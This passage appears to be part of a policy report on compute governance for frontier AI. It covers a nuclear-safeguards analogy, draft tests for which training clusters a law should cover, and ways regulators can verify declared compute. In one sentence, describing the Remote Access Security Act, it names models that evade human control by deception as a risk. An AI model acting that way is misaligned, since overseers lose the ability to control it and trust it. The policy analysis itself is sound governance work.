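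This test missed useful general-purpose goods. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's secret weapons programme had bought industrial equipment that was not on the nuclear lists. The suppliers responded in 1992 with a second list, for goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as precise machine tools. AI chips are more like these machine tools than like centrifuge parts.

Inspectors check material through accounts. The operator measures its stock, records every delivery and shipment, and measures again at the end of the period. In this invented plutonium plant, the figures nearly match:

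| Entry | Plutonium, kg |
|---|---|
| Measured stock at the start | 100 |
| Received | +400 |
| Shipped | −380 |
| Expected stock at the end | 120 |
| Measured stock at the end | 118.5 |
| Unaccounted for | 1.5 |

The missing 1.5 kilograms may be measurement error. If the combined error of all the measurements has a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, a difference this large is common. A difference above 3 kilograms would be very unlikely to arise by chance and would call for an investigation. Inspectors also weigh and sample some containers themselves, because an operator that stole material could falsify its own figures.

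Accounting is weaker at large plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

### Compute as a material to account for

A data centre could keep a similar account in chip-hours. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100s runs for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and the operator declares 70 million for customers' jobs, its own work, repairs and idle time. The remaining 2 million are 2.8% of the total, but at 40% utilisation they could supply about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Four such months would be enough to train a model above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. As at a large plutonium plant, a small percentage of a large cluster's total can be a significant amount.

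But a data centre has no equivalent of the final weighing. Unless somebody diverts it, last month's plutonium is still in the plant or in a recorded shipment, whereas last month's chip-hours are gone and the chips can be used for another job. Without records from the time, an inspector who recounts the chips a year later can't measure how many hours went to a secret training run.

Nuclear work is also harder to conceal afterwards than AI training. Inspectors can wipe surfaces in a building and find microscopic particles that show how far someone enriched uranium there. Once an operator has cleared a chip's memory and deleted the logs, the chip looks the same whether it trained a dangerous model or forecast the weather.

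A significant quantity is based on physics and barely changes, whereas the compute needed for a given capability falls at least threefold a year. If the significant quantity for plutonium fell that fast, it would drop from 8 kilograms to less than 0.9 in two years, and inspectors would have to keep redesigning their checks.

The nuclear analogy works best for manufacturing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that each type of dual-use equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This concentration is a good reason to control and count chips where they are made. The paper also says its proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed for training or if developers could spread training over many sites.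 Algorithms have already reduced training compute enough to weaken the case for nuclear-style limits on training, but not the case for knowing where the chips are.

The analogy is weakest once a model exists, because someone can copy its weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show no loss. If someone steals 10 kilograms of uranium, the plant has 10 kilograms less, which a good enough measurement will reveal.

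## Writing a connection test for hardware and applying it

No law or published bill seems to cover a cluster on the ground that it helped make a model now in use. Several American texts come close. To compare them, suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on four clusters, each run by a different company.

| Cluster | Work | Compute, FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pre-training | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 60% |
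| B | Reinforcement learning | 6 × 10²⁵ | 30% |
| C, rented | Generating synthetic data | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 8% |
| D | Evaluation | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2% |

A law that compared each cluster's work with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover only A.

### The closest existing rules

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on companies that ran very large clusters. These duties would have applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". The operator would have had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train one. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it would also have had to be able to shut down the machines involved.

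That is a test of capacity, because it depends on what the customer could have trained with the compute it bought. A model was covered only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, A's work costs about $84 million, so possibly none of the four operators would have had duties. If the rental price were 20% higher, A would have had them.

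The January 2025 AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department doesn't enforce, contains something closer to a connection test. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) set conditions for data-centre companies that wanted a general authorisation to receive advanced chips. Without permission, such a company could not train a closed model above 10²⁶ FLOP "in whole or in part" outside the United States and 18 partner countries and territories. It also could not rent out computing to train one for a customer headquartered outside those places.

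The words "in part" set no minimum share, so they would cover B as well as A. However, the rule allowed fine-tuning with up to 25% of the original model's training operations. B uses half as much compute as A, which exceeds that limit, but a developer that cut its reinforcement learning to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have stayed within it. The rule also did not restrict inference. This makes C hard to classify, because an older model generating text is performing inference, even if the text is for training a new model.

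The same rule describes rented computing in two ways. Some chip buyers had to certify that they wouldn't provide certain foreign customers with computing "for training" a covered model. The explanation in the Federal Register instead refers to access "sufficient to train" one. B's operator provides computing for training, but not enough to train a whole covered model, so the first phrase covers it and the second doesn't.

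A third approach would regulate what foreign customers do with American chips over the internet. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) would let the government control this access if it poses a risk described in the bill, such as training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to build, carries out automated cyber attacks, or evades human control by deception. The bill links hardware to dangerous capabilities more directly than the other texts do, but it covers only governments, companies and people from countries such as China. It concerns what a customer trains, whether or not anyone later uses the model.

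The House passed its own version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The definition in that version, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), lists no model capabilities. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, was still promoting the legislation in June.

The elements and drafts below are a new construction, which no legislature or court has considered. The percentages in them are illustrative.

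### Share of the compute

A cluster's share is the compute it contributed divided by the total for the model. The operator can prove its own contribution with chip-hours and job records but must get the total from the developer.

C's share also depends on which work counts. If evaluation doesn't count, as under the European Commission's rule, C's share rises from 8% to 8.2%. If generating synthetic data doesn't count either, as on a narrow reading of California's statute, C's share falls to zero. A connection test therefore needs its own rule for which work counts. The rule used here counts all the work in the table.

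A test based only on a cluster's share of training compute becomes too lenient as models grow. If a model takes 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a 10% rule excludes a cluster that supplied 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though that is enough to train a covered model from scratch. A statute can avoid this by also covering any cluster that contributes more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What the cluster did

A cluster can change the model's parameters, produce data for training, evaluate the model or serve it to users. Job records can usually show which of these it did, because a training job regularly saves new versions of the parameters and an evaluation job doesn't.

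The records also have to show how the developer used the results. D helped to shape the model that people use if the developer used D's test scores to choose the best of ten versions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning. If the scores went only into a safety report, D had no effect on the model.

The word "training" is too vague to cover these differences. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimisation algorithms to improve it. That definition fits A's work and part of B's, but it fits C's poorly because C never touches the new model. A phrase like "work whose results changed the parameters" would include all three.

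### Whether the work mattered

It is harder to establish whether the developer could easily have done without a cluster. The developer could nearly always have rented similar chips from someone else. If that were an excuse, any cloud provider could escape coverage by pointing to its competitors. A statute should instead compare the finished model with what it would have been without the computation the cluster performed, whether or not other machines could have performed it.

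For B, the comparison takes fairly little work, because the developer should have a saved version of the model from before reinforcement learning and can run the same tests on both versions.

For C, an exact comparison would mean repeating the pre-training without the synthetic data, at a cost of about $84 million, and then the reinforcement learning, for another $42 million. Training small models with and without the data would cost far less but give only a rough answer. In either case the developer would run the experiment, and it might prefer to find that the data made no difference.

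The results for different clusters don't add up to 100%, because two clusters can both be essential to the same skill. B needed a pre-trained model to improve, and the model might lack its most dangerous skills without B. This evidence therefore can't divide responsibility between the clusters, and it is better suited to disputed cases than to every case.

### Whether anyone uses the model

SB 1047 contains a good starting point for defining use. It set further conditions that a developer had to meet before using a covered model for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, or to legal compliance. That would include a model that only the company's own engineers use to write software, which a definition based on public release would miss.

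Public use is easy to prove, but proving internal use requires the developer's own records, such as staff accounts and request logs, which a cluster's operator normally can't see.

The test also has to cover models derived from the original, or a developer could avoid it by slightly modifying the model before using it. SB 1047 covered derivatives only if they were copies of the covered model, such as unmodified copies or copies combined with other software. That would seem to leave out a smaller model distilled from the original. A connection test could include distilled models that have similar dangerous abilities, much as New York's original distillation clause did.

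Inspections of cluster A could end once it has stopped working on the model and deleted its copy of the weights. People may use the model for years after A has moved on to weather simulations, and there is little reason to keep inspecting A all that time. A duty to keep records could last longer, because records are less of a burden than inspections and may be needed in an investigation years later. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep their safety plans for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

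### What the operator knew

Contracts, order sizes, correspondence and customers' written statements can help prove what an operator knew. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reads BIS's 2025 policy on chips for AI training as putting cloud providers on notice about customers from China and similar countries. The firm adds that officials might then, in some cases, treat a provider as having known about a violation.

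The House's remote access bill sets a lower standard by covering access on a "negligent basis", though it doesn't lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove in criminal cases.

An operator's knowledge of what its cluster is used for makes more sense as a condition for penalties than for coverage. If two clusters do identical work and only one operator knows the work's purpose, a regulator still needs both in its register. Making coverage depend on knowledge would also give operators a reason to learn as little as possible about how their clusters are used.

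A statute also has to specify whose knowledge counts, since one company may own the chips and another may run them. The diffusion rule required both companies to have an authorisation. Under a connection test, the company that schedules the jobs should have the main duties because it has the records, but the owner should at least have to identify that company.

### Three drafts

All three drafts define a covered model as one whose planned or actual training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. A run that the developer stops early remains covered if it has already passed that amount.

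The shortest draft is a bright line:

> A cluster is covered if it performs at least 10% of the compute for a covered model, or more than 10²⁶ FLOP of that compute. Clusters that do the same kind of work for the same model count as one.

An operator that has the developer's figures can use simple division to find out whether it is covered. Any litigation would mostly be about those figures. Without the test's second sentence, the developer could divide B's work among four clusters with 7.5% each, and none of them would be covered.

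Its weakness is that it treats all work alike, so it counts routine computation that adds up to 11% but excludes a 9% share that gave the model its most dangerous skill.

A list of factors deals with this problem directly:

> A cluster is covered if it contributed materially to the abilities of a covered model and that model or a descendant of it is in use. The regulator shall consider the cluster's share, its function, the likely effect of omitting its work, how widely people use the model, and what the operator knew.

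This draft follows the law's purpose most closely and is the hardest to evade by rearranging work. It could also still apply if training methods changed. For example, if developers found a way to produce dangerous skills with 1% of the compute, the regulator could cover the cluster that supplied that compute without waiting for new legislation.

But operators would face the same uncertainty that landowners faced under the "significant nexus" test for wetlands. Reasonable officials could disagree about what is material, and none of them could decide until someone had used the model.

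The third option is a presumption with exemptions:

> A cluster that does any work to develop a covered model is presumed covered. It is exempt if the operator or developer shows that either (a) the clusters doing that kind of work together performed less than 1% of the compute, or (b) the cluster only evaluated the model, and its results did not affect the parameters or the choice of version to use.

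The advantage is that the companies with the evidence have to produce it. Exemption (a) counts clusters together for the same reason the bright line does. If each cluster could claim the exemption separately, a developer could exempt all of B's work by spreading it evenly over 31 clusters.

The presumption initially covers many harmless clusters, and the regulator has to process their operators' claims. A cloud provider may also be unable to prove what its customer did. Letting the developer file for all its suppliers would help with both problems, since one filing could cover all four clusters in the example.

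### Where the drafts disagree

| Cluster | Bright line | List of factors | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 60% pre-training | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B, 30% reinforcement learning | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| C, 8% synthetic data | Not covered | Depends on the data | Covered |
| D, 2% evaluation | Not covered | Probably not covered | Exempt if someone proves it only evaluated |

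The second column of results assumes the model is in use. All three drafts then cover B, which a per-cluster threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss.

The main disagreement is about C. Its 8% share exceeds the EU's compute threshold for putting an entire model in the strictest class. If the older model that writes the data has 500 billion parameters, C could generate about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The bright line excludes C by two percentage points. Lowering the line to 5% would include C, but would lead to a similar dispute over a cluster with 4%.

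Under the list of factors, whether C is covered depends partly on what data it produced. If C produced ordinary prose that the developer could have replaced with public text, its contribution was probably not material. If C produced millions of worked solutions to hacking problems and the model is now unusually good at hacking, the regulator would have a strong case for covering C. Under the presumption, C is covered either way, so the regulator doesn't have to examine the content of the data.

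The drafts differ less about D, but releasing it under the presumption requires paperwork. That seems acceptable if D would otherwise need only a short registration form, but excessive if it would need an expensive audit.

The best choice therefore depends on the duty. The presumption suits registration and record-keeping, where covering D by mistake costs little. The bright line suits expensive duties such as physical security and inspections, because operators need to know about them in advance. The list of factors would work best as a reserve power that lets the regulator impose those expensive duties on a cluster like C, with the duties starting only after the operator has been notified.

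### A run abandoned before release

Suppose the developer stops training after 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP because the model performs badly or behaves dangerously in tests. Nobody uses the model, so the list of factors doesn't cover any of the clusters. The bright line and the presumption still apply, because the unfinished model is already above the threshold.

Those two drafts give the better result here, because a thief could copy the saved weights of an unreleased model, and the developer could resume training a year later. The regulator should particularly want to keep a model secure if the developer abandoned it because it was dangerous. The duties to secure the hardware should end when the developer deletes the weights, or moves them elsewhere and tells the regulator where they are.

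If a run planned to exceed the threshold stops at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model never reaches the threshold, so the clusters should be released once the developer reports that it has cancelled the plan. If the developer later resumes training from the saved weights, the earlier compute should count towards the new total. Otherwise it could train a model above the threshold through a series of cancelled runs that each stay below it.

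The developer may also use the abandoned model to write training data for its successor. This counts as use under the definition borrowed from SB 1047, because the purpose isn't training or evaluating the abandoned model itself. The list of factors could then cover the clusters that produced the abandoned model, even though no customer had access to it.

### A cluster that only serves the model

Suppose a fifth cluster, E, answers customers' requests but contributes nothing to training. Neither the bright line nor the presumption covers it. The list of factors probably doesn't either, because E gives people access to the model's abilities but doesn't contribute to them.

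E is still worth regulating because it holds a complete copy of the weights and its operator could cut off a dangerous user. But adding "or operates" to the three drafts would make them cover every machine with a copy, and would give E duties designed for training, such as reporting its share of a project it took no part in.

A separate rule for serving clusters could focus on protecting the weights and controlling access. The diffusion rule did roughly this. It did not restrict inference, but it required authorised data centres that held the weights of covered models to store them on dedicated devices and to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the centre could offer access through it only via a narrow interface, such as one for answering requests.

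Transferring a one-terabyte model in six months requires a speed of about 63 kilobytes per second. Almost any useful connection is faster than that, so in practice the narrow interface would be the norm. The rule exempted published weights, as any such rule should, because guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing.

E's status should change if its use changes. If the developer uses customers' conversations from E to train the next version, E has helped to produce training data. The statute would have to specify whether that counts. It should probably count only if the developer ran the requests for training, because otherwise every popular chatbot's servers would count as training hardware.

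### A provider that cannot see the workload

C's operator may not know that its chips were generating training data, or that the new model would take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so it can't apply any of the drafts without help.

SB 1047's phrase "sufficient to train" would solve the problem by relying only on what the provider can calculate, but it would impose no duty on C's operator. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a law-firm alert, reports that official guidance from May 2025 uses another measure of size, advising companies to look more closely at data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, which could do C's work in about seven weeks at 40% utilisation. A provider can sensibly use size to decide when to question a customer, but not to determine the answers.

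The diffusion rule had a better way to deal with suppliers seeing only their own sales. It let a buyer receive up to about 1,700 H100s' worth of computing power each year without a licence, counting all suppliers together. The buyer had to certify to each supplier that the new order wouldn't take its total over the limit.

A connection test could work in a similar way. Before a customer uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s for a month, it would have to state in writing:

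- whether the work is for a model with a planned total above 10²⁶ FLOP
- what kind of work it is
- what share of the total the provider's cluster will supply, and the combined share of all clusters doing that kind of work.

The provider could rely on this statement unless it had good reason to doubt it. If a customer claimed to need 20,000 chips for a small website, for example, the provider would have to investigate. A customer that lied would be liable, while the provider would take on duties only once it knew, or should have known, the truth. The cluster would still count as covered from the start, so the regulator could demand whatever records existed.

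Drafters also have to choose carefully which types of cloud service to cover. The Senate's remote access bill covers only infrastructure services, in which a customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, points out that the bill would miss the same customer training on a managed platform, where the provider supplies more of the software. A managed provider will often know more about the job than one that rents out bare machines, so there is little reason to exempt managed platforms.

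### Duties before anyone knows what the model can do

A test based on a model in use can't be applied until training is over, but some duties are useful only before then. In the example, C generates the synthetic data the developer needs for pre-training, so it does its work before there is a new model for it to be connected to. If the regulator decides a year later that C's contribution was material, C may already have deleted its logs and rented its chips to someone else.

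The remote access bills show how much the choice of verb can matter. The 2024 U.S. House version covered uses that "may pose" a serious risk, such as training a model that "could" make weapons easier to build. The House's 2026 text covers access that "could pose" such a risk. The Senate's version requires that the use "has demonstrated" such a risk. Under a literal reading, someone would have to do something dangerous with the chips before the government could control access to them. The government might argue that one demonstration covers later uses of the same type of chip, but the text doesn't make this clear.

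A connection test can use the developer's training plan instead of a finished model, because developers budget their compute before training starts. SB 1047 relied on this by requiring security measures and a safety plan before the first training run of a covered model.

The clusters in the example could therefore have provisional status from the day the developer sets its budget. The developer would send the regulator a list of planned clusters, with the work and expected share of each. All four would keep job records, and any cluster that received the model's weights would have to protect them from then on. After training, the developer would replace the planned shares with actual ones. If tests then showed that the model had no dangerous abilities, the regulator could end the more expensive duties.

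A developer could try to manipulate the plan by overstating the total, which would make every share look smaller. To bring B below 10%, it would have to declare a budget above 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the true figure. The overstatement would show up in the final figures, so the statute needs to penalize developers for declaring budgets they had no honest reason to believe.

Understating the total is a more serious problem. Suppose the developer declares 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, finishes pre-training and then decides to continue. The change of plan may be honest, but C has already done its work without any duties. Although the statute can't make C protect the project retroactively, it can require every provider that supplies one customer with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in a year to keep basic job records, whatever the declared purpose. The diffusion rule required authorised data centres to keep their compliance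 records for five years. A similar period would let the regulator reconstruct C's part in the project even if the developer doubled its budget after C had finished.

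## Checking the facts and contesting a decision

A developer can get around a well-drafted scope rule by understating a training run's compute or by not declaring the run at all. A regulator can check a declared figure against records, but to find an undeclared run it first has to know where to look.

### The developer's own figures

The developer normally supplies the first figure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The paper lists which companies the law should cover among the decisions California still faces.

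According to Erben and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model's training compute, training time and energy consumption, and to give the documents to the authorities on request. For models above the strictest threshold, they propose that the provider also submit the type and number of chips in each training phase, the expected utilisation, the number format and the shortest and longest planned duration.

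An official can then redo the calculation. For example, 20,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer that declared a total of 9 × 10²⁴ would have to explain the difference. But a dishonest developer could also declare only 2,500 chips, which would lower the calculated total to 7.7 × 10²⁴ and make the documents consistent. To detect this, the official would need evidence from someone other than the developer.

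### What a cloud provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial compute providers and studied the privacy policies of large and small ones. They concluded that providers can probably tell what type of work a job is and how much compute it used without reading the customer's code or data.

Compute is the easier of the two to check. Bills record which chips a customer rented and for how long, and are hard for customers to falsify. If the provider assumes a utilisation rate, it can roughly estimate the most compute the customer could have put into one model. The true amount may be lower, because the customer might have trained ten smaller models or run a chatbot instead. Readings from the chips, their memory and the network give a better estimate, but still only an upper limit, because some operations may have served another purpose.

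In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips usually work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A provider can look for these signs to identify the type of work, and many providers already collect such readings to improve their service. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what large jobs are for, compare the declarations with these readings, and investigate when the two do not match.

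Providers can't normally tell which data a customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. In the earlier example of four clusters, the operator of cluster C would see a large inference job but wouldn't know that the resulting text was meant for training another model.

The evidence for automatic classification is weaker than the often-quoted 95% accuracy suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents the figure as accuracy in identifying AI training. Heim and colleagues describe the same result as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, which is different from separating training from all other work. They add that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few hardware configurations, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake sends a false report to a regulator.

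Customers who want to avoid detection can also split their work into smaller jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether frontier training can work this way, but providers that don't share information would struggle to notice it.

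When one provider supplies most of the chips, it helps to track a customer's computing speed as well as its total use, because the speed shows how soon the customer could reach a threshold. This helps much less when the developer owns the cloud company, because the records then come from the firm under investigation.

A European regulator may also be unable to get the records. Erben and colleagues find that its legal authority to demand them is unclear, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for proof of compliance. This would help honest developers settle doubts, but the regulator would learn little about the others.

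### Independent estimates and whistleblowers

A regulator can compare the developer's hardware and design estimates with a third, based on electricity use. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, 20,000 H100s use about 43 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, while 2,500 use about 5. The regulator could therefore detect a false chip count from the utility bill, provided the building had no other large users of electricity.

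Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between estimates as evidence of a violation, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That leaves a wide range of smaller gaps for which the regulator can only ask for the underlying numbers. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures can't expose fraud if the false figures are consistent with each other.

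Another proposal is to look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This is a reasonable way to choose which developers to question, but unusually good performance is poor evidence of a false report. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with much less training compute, so an official who assumed that better scores meant more compute would have wrongly suspected OpenAI of hiding a larger run.

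Whistleblowers can reveal things that meters don't record, such as an instruction to leave a training run out of the accounts. A run that costs tens of millions of dollars involves engineers, finance staff and often a cloud provider, so several people will usually know about it. The AI Act already applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of violations, and Erben and colleagues recommend secure reporting channels for employees of both developers and cloud companies. But a regulator can't plan inspections around tips, and few employees may come forward if they could lose their jobs.

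### Looking for undeclared runs

A regulator can use a map of large clusters to identify which companies could have trained a covered model. Some of the information is public. For example, Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Regulators can add cluster reports, chip sales, satellite images and energy data, although small sites are much harder to find.

Identity checks on large cloud customers help identify companies that rent clusters rather than own them. One proposal would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the legal threshold. A customer can still divide its orders among providers, so the warnings work best if a regulator combines those from different providers.

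Inspectors can also visit a data centre and compare the hardware with the operator's declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as possible today, but inspections need many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### Checks built into hardware

The same paper reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each one is, based on published research rather than new tests. The table shows the mechanisms most useful for checking facts.

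| Mechanism | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | Which chips a customer rented, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now with cooperative customers, near-term against evasion |
| Physical inspection | What hardware is on site | Deployable now |
| Customer identity checks | Who controls a large account | Near-term |
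| Software-based location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | Needs research and development |
| Protected processing areas in chips | Selected facts about a job, without its code or data | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Whether the declared process produced the model | Needs research and development |

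The paper classes six mechanisms as verification, meaning that they confirm a claim is true. Only physical inspection can be used now. The more advanced mechanisms could provide better evidence with less intrusion. In proof of training, a developer would regularly save the model's parameters and a record of the data used. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of training and check whether it produced the next saved version. Researchers haven't yet made this both secure and efficient at frontier scale.

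Some chips can run code in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that a job stayed below a compute threshold without revealing the model. The H100 has such an area. But frontier training uses thousands of chips, and according to the paper, current versions of the protected area don't support jobs that run on several chips at once.

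On-chip meters have three main designs. The cheapest reuses the H100's existing counters, but someone who controls the chip's firmware might falsify their readings. A separate processor in a sealed enclosure would be harder to tamper with, though its effect on speed is unknown. The third design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, which avoids relying on one component but leaves each circuit exposed to physical attack.

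The paper argues that these devices don't need to be impossible to break. Against a company, it is enough that cheating costs more than complying. Against a government, the device should leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later. This standard is more realistic, but even devices that meet it are years away, so a law that takes effect soon has to rely mainly on records, inspections and people.

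### When notice is due

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or learning that it will be met. It can be hard to say when a company "knows" that it will meet the threshold, and Erben and colleagues compare six possible moments.

| Stage | Usual timing | Drawback of notice at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planning infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Very uncertain compute figure |
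| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Still substantial uncertainty |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Plans may still change |
| Committing resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Starting training | First day | Too late to influence the spending decision |
| Finishing training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Too late for preventive measures |

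The study recommends the moment when the developer commits resources to pre-training. By then, the developer has a reliable estimate but hasn't yet used most of the compute. The study is advice to the Commission's research centre, not official policy.

Under the timing in the table, the Commission can still receive notice after training starts. If a developer commits its resources ten days before training and uses the full two weeks, the Commission learns of the run four days into training. The provider's duties already apply by then because they begin with pre-training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The study's summary instead recommends a first notice three to four weeks before training, when the developer decides how much compute to allocate, and more detailed notices once training is complete and once the model is final. This would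 give the regulator more time to prepare, and the early notice could be short.

A single moment of commitment doesn't suit every project. The company in the report's opening example planned 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, just below the threshold. If it planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it knew before training that the total would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. If it decided to add reinforcement learning only after pre-training, the two weeks should start from that decision. For models that are trained continuously, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice when they commit to a programme they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

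### Contesting a classification

When a provider notifies the Commission that its model crosses the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, it can submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission decides whether the provider has supported those arguments well enough.

The threshold creates a presumption that the model matches the most advanced ones, so the best evidence against it is probably a comparison with those models. A provider has a reasonable case if its finished model performs far worse on a broad set of tests. Before training, there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the planned model's design or function with existing models at that stage. That evidence is weaker, so the provider may do better to return with test results later.

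The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, whatever its training compute, based on criteria such as the model's test results, data, types of input and output, and number of users. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months, but needs new, detailed and objective reasons. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that in both procedures the Commission has broad discretion and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. A provider with a harmless model may therefore have to pay for compliance until its challenge succeeds. A provider can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but this doesn't automatically suspend the duties either.

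Orrick points out that the final version of the Commission's guidelines treats compute above the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and the type of output, only as indications that a model is general-purpose. A provider can therefore decide for itself that its model is too specialised to count, at the risk that the Commission later disagrees. An earlier draft proposed a figure below 10²³ and presumed that a model above that figure was general-purpose if it could generate text or images, unless the provider showed otherwise.

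California's SB 53 has no comparable procedure for showing that a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is harmless. New York's amended Act closely follows California's and doesn't appear to have one either. A developer can still argue that it counted correctly and stayed below the threshold. In the earlier example of a project that used synthetic data, the total was 8.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP under one counting rule, which is below the threshold, and 10.46 × 10²⁵ under another, which is above it. A developer might not learn which rule applies until the state has sued it for a penalty. Legislators could let developers ask for a binding ruling before training, which would settle such questions at much lower cost than a lawsuit.

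FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, objected in the EU's consultation that FLOP figures are costly for regulators and courts to determine, and warned of weak enforcement. This is a serious problem for models close to a threshold. For models further from it, a rough estimate is enough. A court wouldn't need an exact figure to decide that a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP had passed 10²⁵.

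### Searches and business records in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable government searches, limits how American regulators can collect this evidence. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that the limits depend mainly on whether officials want usage records or the customer's own data.

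In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers had no protected privacy in the numbers they dialled, because the phone company recorded them for business purposes. Lu expects courts to treat chip purchases and usage logs the same way. Encrypted training data is more like the contents of a call. She argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy, citing later decisions that protected location records and the data stored on phones. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create that expectation, because encrypting a message resembles writing it in code or a foreign language. Courts hadn't settled the question when Lu wrote.

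Cloud providers also have rights in their own records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. A compute law should therefore let a provider challenge a demand for records before it can be penalized for refusing.

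A private company can search its own systems without involving the Fourth Amendment, but a law that makes it search on the government's behalf can turn it into a government agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court found that Google wasn't acting as a government agent when it scanned files for images of child abuse. The law required Google to report such images if it found them, but not to look for them. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule on foreign cloud customers similarly required providers to report only the training runs they knew about.

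This affects the connection test in the previous section, which gives a provider duties once it "should have known" that its customer's statement was false. If that phrase required providers to inspect customers' files, it would invite a legal challenge. A statute could avoid this by listing the signs that should raise suspicion, such as the size of an order or a pattern of chip use.

### Compelled disclosure

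The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, the government can more easily require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks reports of a customer's identity, payment details and compute use would probably qualify.

A duty to report whether a customer's model could help with cyber attacks is riskier, because the provider has to make a judgement, often without seeing the model. Under the previous section's bright-line draft, a provider reports an amount of compute, but under the list-of-factors draft, someone must decide whether a cluster contributed "materially" to a model's abilities. The regulator should make that judgement and ask the provider only for facts.

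Lu thinks the duty most vulnerable to legal challenge is one to build a way around customers' encryption. It would force companies to write code that contradicts their own privacy promises, and would expose many customers who have nothing to do with dangerous models. Other scholars reply that purely functional code isn't protected speech. The issue arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to bypass the security of a suspect's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way before a court could settle the issue (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). Enforcing a compute threshold doesn't require such a duty, since chip-hours can be counted without decrypting anything.

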